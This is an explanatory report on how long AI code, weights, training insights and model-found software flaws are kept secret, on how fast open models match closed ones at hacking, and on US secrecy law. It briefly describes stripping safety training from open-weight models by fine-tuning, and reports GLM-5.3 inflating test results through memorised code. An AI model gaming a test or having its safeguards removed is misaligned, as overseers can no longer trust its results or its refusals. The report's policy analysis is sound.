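# How long to keep sensitive AI code and models secret

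## What is held back, and the different ways it ages

Developers of artificial intelligence, and the governments that oversee them, sometimes keep parts of AI work secret because they judge them too dangerous to release. They may withhold a program's code, the trained model, the know-how behind it or, more recently, discoveries a model has made, such as flaws in widely used software. Government rules for technical secrets predate AI and commonly last for years or decades. But when a company withholds a leading model, another developer often publishes a comparable one within months, so a restriction that long can easily outlast its purpose, though it can also end while the danger remains.

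### Code, weights, insights and findings

Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. In AI, it includes the programs that train and run a model, and the software around the model that lets it use other tools, called a harness. Copying code takes seconds and needs no special equipment. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally put about 500,000 lines of code from its coding tool Claude Code on a public platform in March 2026. People mirrored the code across GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic used a copyright request to get more than 8,000 copies and adaptations taken down. But by then, one programmer had used AI tools to rewrite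 the code in other languages, which kept it available, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. The leak included the harness but not the model.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in questions and receive answers, while the developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call open-weight models "open source", a little loosely, because most releases leave out the training data or the full code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Outsiders can therefore use and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

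After releasing a closed model, its developer can still watch for abuse, cut off an account, or fix a fault for every user at once. A developer that releases a model's weights openly can do none of this. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that hosting sites can delete a model's files, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Licence terms do not help much either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

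The safeguards inside a downloaded model are also easy to remove. A user can retrain the model on a small number of harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that only one skilled team has to do this, because it can then post the stripped version for everybody else. The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes open-weight models. Some methods try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, but the framework reports that researchers have broken the best of them by retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data lasts better, but a developer has to do that before training the model.

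Outsiders can steal a closed model's weights or copy some of its abilities without access to the weights. A leading model is an attractive target for theft because it costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. This requires only access to the stronger model's service, so selling access to a closed model gives other developers a way to copy some of its abilities.

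An algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to build or train a model better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, includes in this category new model designs, training methods, ways of cleaning data, and techniques that make a finished model run faster or answer better. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others fit into a few sentences and can leak through an overheard phone call, a glimpse of a screen or a conversation at a party. The study lists 44 routes by which insights can leak, and the experts it consulted rated the routes that involve people as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

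Nobody can take back an idea once other people have heard it. But an idea is less immediately useful than a file. A thief with the right machines can run a leading model as soon as they have its weights, while a thief with a training method still needs data, engineers and far more computing power. Someone who has all that can benefit from the method in one model after another. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. That seems right for a well-funded rival and probably wrong for a small criminal group. The two kinds of material overlap a little, because someone who studies a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it.

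Findings are results that a model produces and that could do harm in their own right. Most of the publicly known ones are software flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects to the projects' maintainers. Other findings concern cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The company could publish both attacks at little risk because neither affected any system in use.

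A finding can be as short as an insight and is just as impossible to take back once disclosed. But unlike the other kinds of material, it has a remedy. The maintainers can repair the flaw, and describing it is then harmless to everyone who has installed the repair.

### Secrecy, limited release and delay

"Withheld" can mean several things. Under secrecy, outsiders don't know the content and may not even know it exists. In a limited release, only selected users get access. With delayed publication, everyone eventually gets the material, and the dispute is only about when.

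These arrangements form a continuum, which the US government described fairly early. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on openly available weights. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the 2023 Biden order that had required the report, but its account of the choices is still useful. A developer can release weights, code, data and documentation separately, each with its own conditions. It can also give vetted researchers more than it gives the public, which the NTIA called structured access, or publish in steps and watch for harm between them, which is staged release.

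The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a similar scale with seven levels. It runs from models that no outsider can use at all, such as Google's Flamingo, to models whose weights, data and code are published without restrictions. Flamingo's name and existence are public knowledge, so a fully closed model need not be a secret one. A secret finding can also leave a public trace. For each software flaw in its records, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can feasibly recover the details from the hash, but once they are released, anyone can use it to check that the company has not altered them since it was published.

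A restriction can also cover only one of a model's abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The model had reached what the company calls a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Tse and colleagues, GLM-5.3 was released in stages, with vetted security partners testing it first in controlled settings, broader access following through an online service, and the weights coming out only after the safety evaluations were complete.

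That order makes sense because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, an asymmetry the same framework treats as basic. Waiting also does harm, and some of that harm is equally permanent. Defenders who can run a model on their own machines can use it to look for weaknesses in their systems and to respond to attacks. If they have to wait, an intruder may get in through a hole they would have found. The asymmetry is therefore a good reason to leave the irreversible step until last, but it does not settle how long the earlier steps should take.

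### Commercial life, catch-up time and hazard life

Arguments about how long to hold something back often mix up three lengths of time. A model's commercial life is the time until a newer product replaces it, which the developer and its competitors determine. Catch-up time runs from a closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it on a stated measure, so whoever is building open-weight models determines it. Hazard life is the time until defences make the model's dangerous ability harmless. It depends largely on people outside the AI industry, such as those who maintain software or the companies that make DNA to order and can screen their customers' requests.

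A model can remain dangerous long after it stops being commercially useful. If Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models it uses to find software flaws, with a better one, the old weights could still find every flaw they had found before. Most of those flaws would still be there. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported from Mythos Preview and its other models, it knew of repairs to 629, or about one in eight. This figure is only a rough guide, because some of the reports were only days old, which makes the repair rate look worse than it is, and a repair doesn't protect users until they install it. Even so, a thief who obtained the retired model would have many unrepaired flaws to attack.

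A secret can also lose its value while remaining secret. OpenAI did not release the weights of its o1 model, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with comparable results on a number of benchmarks (standard tests of ability). After that, people no longer needed o1's weights to run a model of about that quality. A rival can catch up on one kind of task and lag on another, so a catch-up time means little unless the measure is stated.

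Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the "shelf life" of an insight as ending when a better technique replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently. They expect some insights to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. When the shelf life ends, the holder loses that advantage, but the technique may still be just as dangerous.

Once an equally capable open model is available, restricting the first one loses most of its benefit, but the hazard continues, and more people can now cause it. A delay can give defenders time to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. If they don't finish in that time, restricting the original model for longer won't help them much, because attackers can use the open one.

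Hazard life is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Anyone can see when a newer product or an equal open model appears, but the end of a hazard depends on how well thousands of separate organisations have protected themselves. Tse and colleagues account for this in their test for release, under which the same model can be too dangerous for a society with weak defences but acceptable for one with strong defences. Nobody can therefore estimate a hazard life from the model alone, and an estimate made on release day may need revision.

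### How a restriction ends

A restriction can end on a fixed date, when a specified event happens, or when it is not renewed, or it can have no set end. In practice, these differ in who has to act. Nobody has to act if the date is fixed. If the end depends on an event, somebody has to bring the event about or at least confirm that it has happened. A renewal rule requires action from whoever wants the secrecy to continue. If a restriction has no set end, anyone who wants it lifted has to act.

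Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* combines a date with an event. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027 onwards, the company aims to share details publicly after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, or when a fix comes out, if that is sooner. (The deadline for earlier reports is 90 days.) It generally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days after a fix is available so that users have time to install it. A fixed date lets everyone plan and gives a slow maintainer a reason to hurry, but it arrives whether or not anyone has fixed the flaw.

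Tying disclosure to an event can track the danger more closely than a fixed period, if the event is well chosen. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* keeps findings private at first and usually makes them public only after the software's vendor or maintainer has explicitly agreed, with some exceptions. This protects users while the vendor works on a repair. But a vendor that never answers, or that doesn't want its mistakes publicized, could in principle keep a finding private for good unless an exception applies. For GLM-5.3, the event was the completion of safety evaluations and release preparations. A developer that decides for itself when such work is complete can make the delay as long or as short as it likes.

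Anthropic's policy allows renewal on a small scale. A maintainer who is making progress as the deadline approaches can ask for 14 more days. If the maintainer does not ask, or the company refuses, the details come out on schedule. Such a rule helps by forcing somebody to look at the case again. That review is more useful when refusal is a real possibility, because a renewal granted out of habit is hard to distinguish from having no end date.

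Closed weights and most insights are ordinarily withheld with no end date. A company that retires a closed model generally has no duty to publish it, so the weights stay unpublished unless someone decides to release them, and many restrictions last for a period that nobody chose. The company may have no bad motive, since reviewing old material takes time and brings it little benefit.

These rules bind only the people who agreed to them or whom the law can reach. A leak, a theft or an independent discovery can end secrecy at any time. If an insight is short enough to repeat in conversation, this can happen long before the official date, and the owner may not find out.

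## How quickly open models catch up

Several groups have measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, which limits how long it is useful to guard a closed model's weights. Most of their recent estimates fall between three and eight months, and much of the spread comes from which tests they chose and how they measured the delay.

### How to compute a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open model and find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the same test. The lag is the time between their release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index that combines several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, scored 51. The earliest closed model to score at least that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, so the lag was 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 was still well behind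 the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

Benchmark scores are noisy, so measuring the lag requires a rule for when two models count as level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 data, the open model GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.00, a difference too small to show that GLM-5.1 hadn't caught up. Epoch therefore recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. This rule is generous to open models. When Epoch instead required a higher score outright, its estimate of open models' average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

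The measured lag also depends on when the count starts. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available, finds the last date on which the best closed model was no better, and counts the days since then. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60 and beat GPT-5, which had come out more than eight months earlier. But GPT-5 stayed at or near the front until the autumn. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45, came out on 18 November 2025, and counting from that date gives a lag of about five months. The five-month figure measures how far open models trail the frontier, meaning the best models of any kind. Someone deciding whether to keep guarding GPT-5's weights needs the catch-up time for GPT-5 itself, and the eight-month figure is closer to that.

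### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it reported a gap of four months for the year so far. That is well within the earlier confidence interval, and Epoch changed its method between the two reports, so the increase is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

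The lag also varies widely around the three-month average, so a developer who plans around that average can be badly wrong. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

Epoch also measures the gap in points, which gives a rough check on the gap in months. In early 2026, the best open model was 8 points behind the best closed one on average. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, closed developers need about seven months to gain 8 points. This is closer to the six months found in the strict comparison than to the headline figure of four months, which is probably lower partly because it uses a generous rule for what counts as a match.

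These figures cover open models of any size, and the largest need expensive servers. In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at open models that it estimated would fit, after compression, in the memory of a single top-end gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. It compared the trend line for the best of these small models with the one for the best models overall. The small models lagged by 6.3 months on one combined index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a ranking in which people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch warns that the real lag may be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. The memory estimate also assumed fairly short texts, and a model working through a long cyberattack needs more memory, so these numbers don't show that an attacker could soon run a leading hacking model at home.

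### Hacking ability

General indexes mix hacking with mathematics, science questions and other subjects, so a restriction meant to slow down attackers needs a narrower measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

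AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years in the field, 19 suited those with three to ten years, and eight called for an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with a limit on how much text it could process. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

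"About as well" is partly a matter of judgement. In *Import AI 465*, Clark places DeepSeek V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the same tasks. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so by that ranking the lag is between five and eight months.

The second kind of test was a simulated company network, which AISI calls a cyber range. The one it describes in most detail has about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps in sequence to finish the attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. The step count alone also doesn't show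 whether a model got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for that step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

The open models were cheaper to run. In each comparison, AISI counted only tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's bill could differ. But an attacker who waits a few months after a closed model appears and then uses an open one may be able to afford many more attempts.

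A shorter lag in months does not necessarily mean that open models are closer in ability, because closed models have been improving faster. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. At those rates, the middle of the old range of lags (eight months) equals one doubling, and the middle of the new range (five and a half months) equals slightly more than one. The comparison is rough because the doubling times come from a different measure than the lags, but it suggests that the gap in ability may have stayed about the same, even though defenders have less time before open models catch up.

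### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the leading American models, whose outer safeguards the testers switched off to measure their full ability.

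On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. That one success may matter more than the average to an attacker who can easily try again. Retrying is harder on a real network than in the simulation, which has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

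The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, well ahead of the earlier open model GLM-5.2, which scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

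### Why one model has several lags

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 the leading open model. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability, while AISI later found a lag of five months on its narrow hacking tasks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, which several groups have tested, was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, but similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability.

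| What the test measured | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Index of hard general benchmarks (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Hacking ability (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| 32-step simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

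The weights are the same in every row. Open models seem to do relatively well on short, self-contained problems and worse on those that require linking many steps, so a group that tests only short problems will find a shorter lag.

Old benchmarks can also make a lag look shorter than it is. Once most good models score close to the maximum, the benchmark can no longer separate them, so an open model that is still behind appears to have caught up. Epoch AI describes this happening between two closed models. Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them, so the difference was hard to see until harder tests came out.

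Developers can also tune a model to the tests. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Clark suspects something similar of Kimi K3. How useful a lag is for deciding how long to keep a model closed therefore depends partly on whether the benchmark resembles the attack of concern and whether the open model's developer could have practised on it.

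### What release dates and test scores leave out

Nearly all of these calculations date a closed model from its release, but the developer had it before then. Epoch points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Open models therefore trail the best existing models by longer than the figures show, though it is hard for outsiders to tell how much longer. For defenders, the release date is often the right one to use, because a model that nobody outside the company can run doesn't help them find flaws in their own systems.

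Open models' release dates can also be ambiguous, though this is a smaller problem. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but planned to publish the weights two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The loss of control begins when the weights are published, so measuring the lag only to the announcement slightly understates it.

Testers may also fail to get the best out of an open model. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it can involve better instructions, better tools or further training. AISI did no elicitation specifically for the open models, and thinks its results probably understate their ability slightly. After release, anyone can work on such improvements, so a model that is six months behind the closed models available at its release may later narrow the gap with them.

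Memorisation causes an error in the other direction. Irregular, a security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what the testers changed, which wouldn't help it with unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag is unclear.

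Researchers can measure a lag only after open models have closed the gap, and none of these corrections removes that bigger limitation. AISI says its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps, those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, describe the model's exploit development as a "step-change" and a main reason Anthropic restricted access. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but found its real-world gain in discovering flaws much harder to establish. If open models had kept following the old trend five or six months behind, they would have needed about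 a year to match Mythos Preview.

Open models needed four or five months to catch up on at least one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's own comparison on ExploitBench. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and was arguing that GLM-5.3's release was dangerous, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, a company has little obvious reason to understate its own model's lead.

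The other evidence is less clear. Epoch's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 at the level of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the model's August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back from the October publication gives March or April, which only just reaches Mythos Preview's appearance. In Irregular's own attack scenarios, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular compared this with a progression it had seen in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

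The evidence that an open model has matched Mythos Preview is weakest for long attacks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network in six of ten attempts, and a second network that no model had solved before in three of ten. Kimi K3 had completed the first network in one of ten attempts. As of early December 2026, the evidence supports the claim that an open model has matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for one heavily studied piece of software, but not at hacking in general.

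### Preparation time

The catch-up time matters to defenders mainly because it limits how long they have to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. AISI describes this period as a short window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act. Defenders without access benefit less, though they know roughly what is coming and can improve their security in ordinary ways.

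In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner makes a broader version of this argument. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones the "adaptation buffer". She argues that it can start as soon as people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability, even before anyone releases a model that has it. She thought the buffer had already started for models that could help novices make known pathogens. The buffer therefore gets longer if forecasts improve or open release is delayed.

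Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, securing weights and building in safeguards. She accepts that such measures could be useful but thinks they cannot work indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a few very large computing centres, but to keep a fixed ability out of everybody's hands it would have to control more people and machines each year, until it was policing gaming computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Epoch's results for gaming cards support her general point, at least for the abilities that ordinary benchmarks measure.

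Toner's alternative is to delay the spread somewhat and use the time to prepare. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences, building the best models into defensive tools before attackers have equivalents, and planning for recovery from large attacks. For biology, her examples include screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She acknowledges that this might not be enough. The delay could be too short, infrastructure operators could be too slow, or somebody could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that last case, there could be almost no time to prepare, because people would already have the weights.

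Some defenders have better models than attackers, which helps, but Toner treats this as only part of the answer. Finding a flaw first is of limited use if the repair takes months to reach users. The repair can even help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome, into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computer work and 20 minutes of human attention. To counter attacks like these, defenders have to get repairs to users faster.

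## Official secrecy in the United States: one year, ten years, 25 years or no limit

The US government has three main legal ways to keep technical information secret, each for a different length of time. Officials can classify government information, in most cases for up to 25 years. They can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret for a year, and can renew the order repeatedly. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, with no end date. The government built this system in the 1940s and 1950s, long before open AI models began to match closed ones within months. It does not cover most of what a private AI company wants to protect.

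### Classified government information

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009) sets the rules for classification. It still applied in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, or ISOO (2026), told agencies which of the order's exemptions they could use. Only certain officials can classify information for the first time. They must be able to identify or describe the damage they expect disclosure to do to national security, and they must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. They may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition.

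The official also has to decide at the start when the secrecy will end. Under the order, this should be a date or event that reflects how long the information will stay sensitive. For example, an official who classifies a flaw in a government network could choose the day the flaw is fixed. If the official cannot determine an earlier date or event, the period is ten years from the decision, or up to 25 years if the information is sensitive enough to need it. The ten-year fallback is also the easiest choice for an official who doesn't want to think hard about the date.

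Officials can extend the period later, but only up to 25 years from the date of the document, and they have to apply the same standards as for a new classification. The identities of confidential human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are exempt from these limits from the start.

Anyone who writes a new document from classified sources must mark it with the longest secrecy period of any source. If a short report on an AI system draws on one 25-year document, the report gets that document's declassification date, even if the rest of its contents would have become public after five years.

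Records that the government keeps permanently for their historical value are automatically declassified on 31 December of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. An agency can ask to exempt specific information in nine categories, which include weapons of mass destruction, US cryptologic systems, advanced technology in weapons and current vulnerabilities of national security systems. It has to notify the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel at least a year ahead, explain why the information must stay secret, and propose a new date or a verifiable event for declassification. The Panel can refuse, and the agency head can then appeal to the President.

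Most exempted information is declassified after 50 years, but the Panel can allow 75 years or longer. ISOO's August 2026 list names seven bodies that may withhold some information beyond 75 years, including the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Mint. Only the NSA may do so for information about cryptologic systems, the category closest to the cryptographic weaknesses that AI models have begun to find. A government finding of that kind could therefore stay secret for more than 75 years.

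Secrecy can also end earlier. Officials are supposed to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification. People with authorised access can challenge a classification, and their agency must offer an impartial review, protect them from retribution and tell them that they can appeal to the Panel. Members of the public can request a review too, but they have to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard if they don't know it exists. The agency can turn them down if it reviewed the same information in the past two years, and it can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists.

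A leak does not automatically end a classification, even if it reveals identical information. Nor does the order automatically declassify information when someone else discovers it independently. An official could end the classification early by deciding that disclosure would no longer cause damage. This gap matters for AI because rivals often catch up long before the ten-year date.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

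A patent application has to describe an invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, so publishing one can show a hostile country how to do the same. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes the procedure. The Patent Office screens applications against a list of sensitive technologies and sends possible matches to the relevant agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent. The inventor, and anyone else who knows of the invention, must then keep it secret or risk a fine, prison and the loss of the patent.

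The current list is classified. The latest public version dates from 1971 and includes chemical weapons, but also inflatable boats and solar generators, so inventors can find it hard to predict whether an application will result in a secrecy order.

In peacetime a secrecy order lasts one year. To renew it, the agency must determine that the national interest still requires secrecy. Under the statute, in FindLaw's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a wartime order lasts until one year after hostilities end, and an order during a national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 kept orders in force for nearly three decades, so yearly renewals did not really begin until 1979.

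Secrecy orders rarely end, according to the Patent Office's figures for 2020 to 2024, which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. For 2025, *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives the number of orders in force and the number of new ones on private inventors. The unsigned article *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), evidently updated since then, gives the numbers of new and lifted orders. Neither is an official source, but their figures fit the official total for 2024 exactly.

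| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |
| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 18 |

In 2025 the government lifted about 30 secrecy orders, or one in every 200. At that rate, lifting the orders now in force would take more than two centuries. Agencies may still be reviewing each order carefully. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, and some of those may stay sensitive for decades. But a yearly review that ends so few orders gives an inventor little more hope than a restriction with no end date. A Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the period as however long the national security interest requires.

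By the time an order ends, the invention may have lost its commercial value. The Patent Office told the Federation of American Scientists that it had no record of patents on any of the inventions released in 2018. One application filed in 1936 for a cipher device became a patent only in 2000, when the device was long obsolete.

An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift a secrecy order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks this is unlikely to work, partly because the inventor may not know what worried the agency. Inventors can also claim compensation, but a congressional committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real". Few inventors have gone to court, so judges have had little chance to decide whether the orders are an unlawful prior restraint (a ban on speech before publication).

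Nestor also argues that secrecy orders have worked less well since a reform of patent law took effect in 2013. The reform widened the exceptions that let inventors disclose an invention publicly before applying for a patent. If an inventor does that, a secrecy order comes too late to keep the invention secret.

### Nuclear-weapon data

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons is secret from the start, without anyone having to classify it. So is data on producing the nuclear material for them. The Act's term for all this is Restricted Data, and people often call the principle "born secret". It applies wherever the data originates, so on the government's reading, a private physicist who works out a weapon design at home has created a secret that he may not publish. The Department of Energy, which administers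 these rules, has called the doctrine controversial.

Restricted Data has no expiry date and needs no renewal. It stays secret until the government decides that publishing it would not pose undue risk. In the mid-1950s, for instance, the government opened up much of its work on civilian reactors.

There is good reason to set no fixed date for releasing bomb designs. A working design can't be patched the way a software flaw can, and one from the 1940s would still be dangerous today. But the case for secrecy also depends on whom it can still keep out. Britain and China developed hydrogen bombs without much delay despite American secrecy. Secrecy probably does more to stop a small group than a state with its own physicists.

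### What these rules could reach in AI

Executive Order 13526 applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. This covers a model that an agency trains on its own intelligence reports, or one that a contractor builds for the military. It also covers an agency's tests of a private model, so the capability threshold in Executive Order 14409 can be classified even though the models it applies to are commercial products.

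The weights of a model that a company trains with its own money are normally outside the order. A government agency that buys access to the company's service doesn't thereby own the model behind it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 memorandum that requires anyone, including a supplier, to get approval before disabling or modifying an AI system that the armed forces depend on. That gives the government more power over its suppliers, but it doesn't give the government ownership of the weights.

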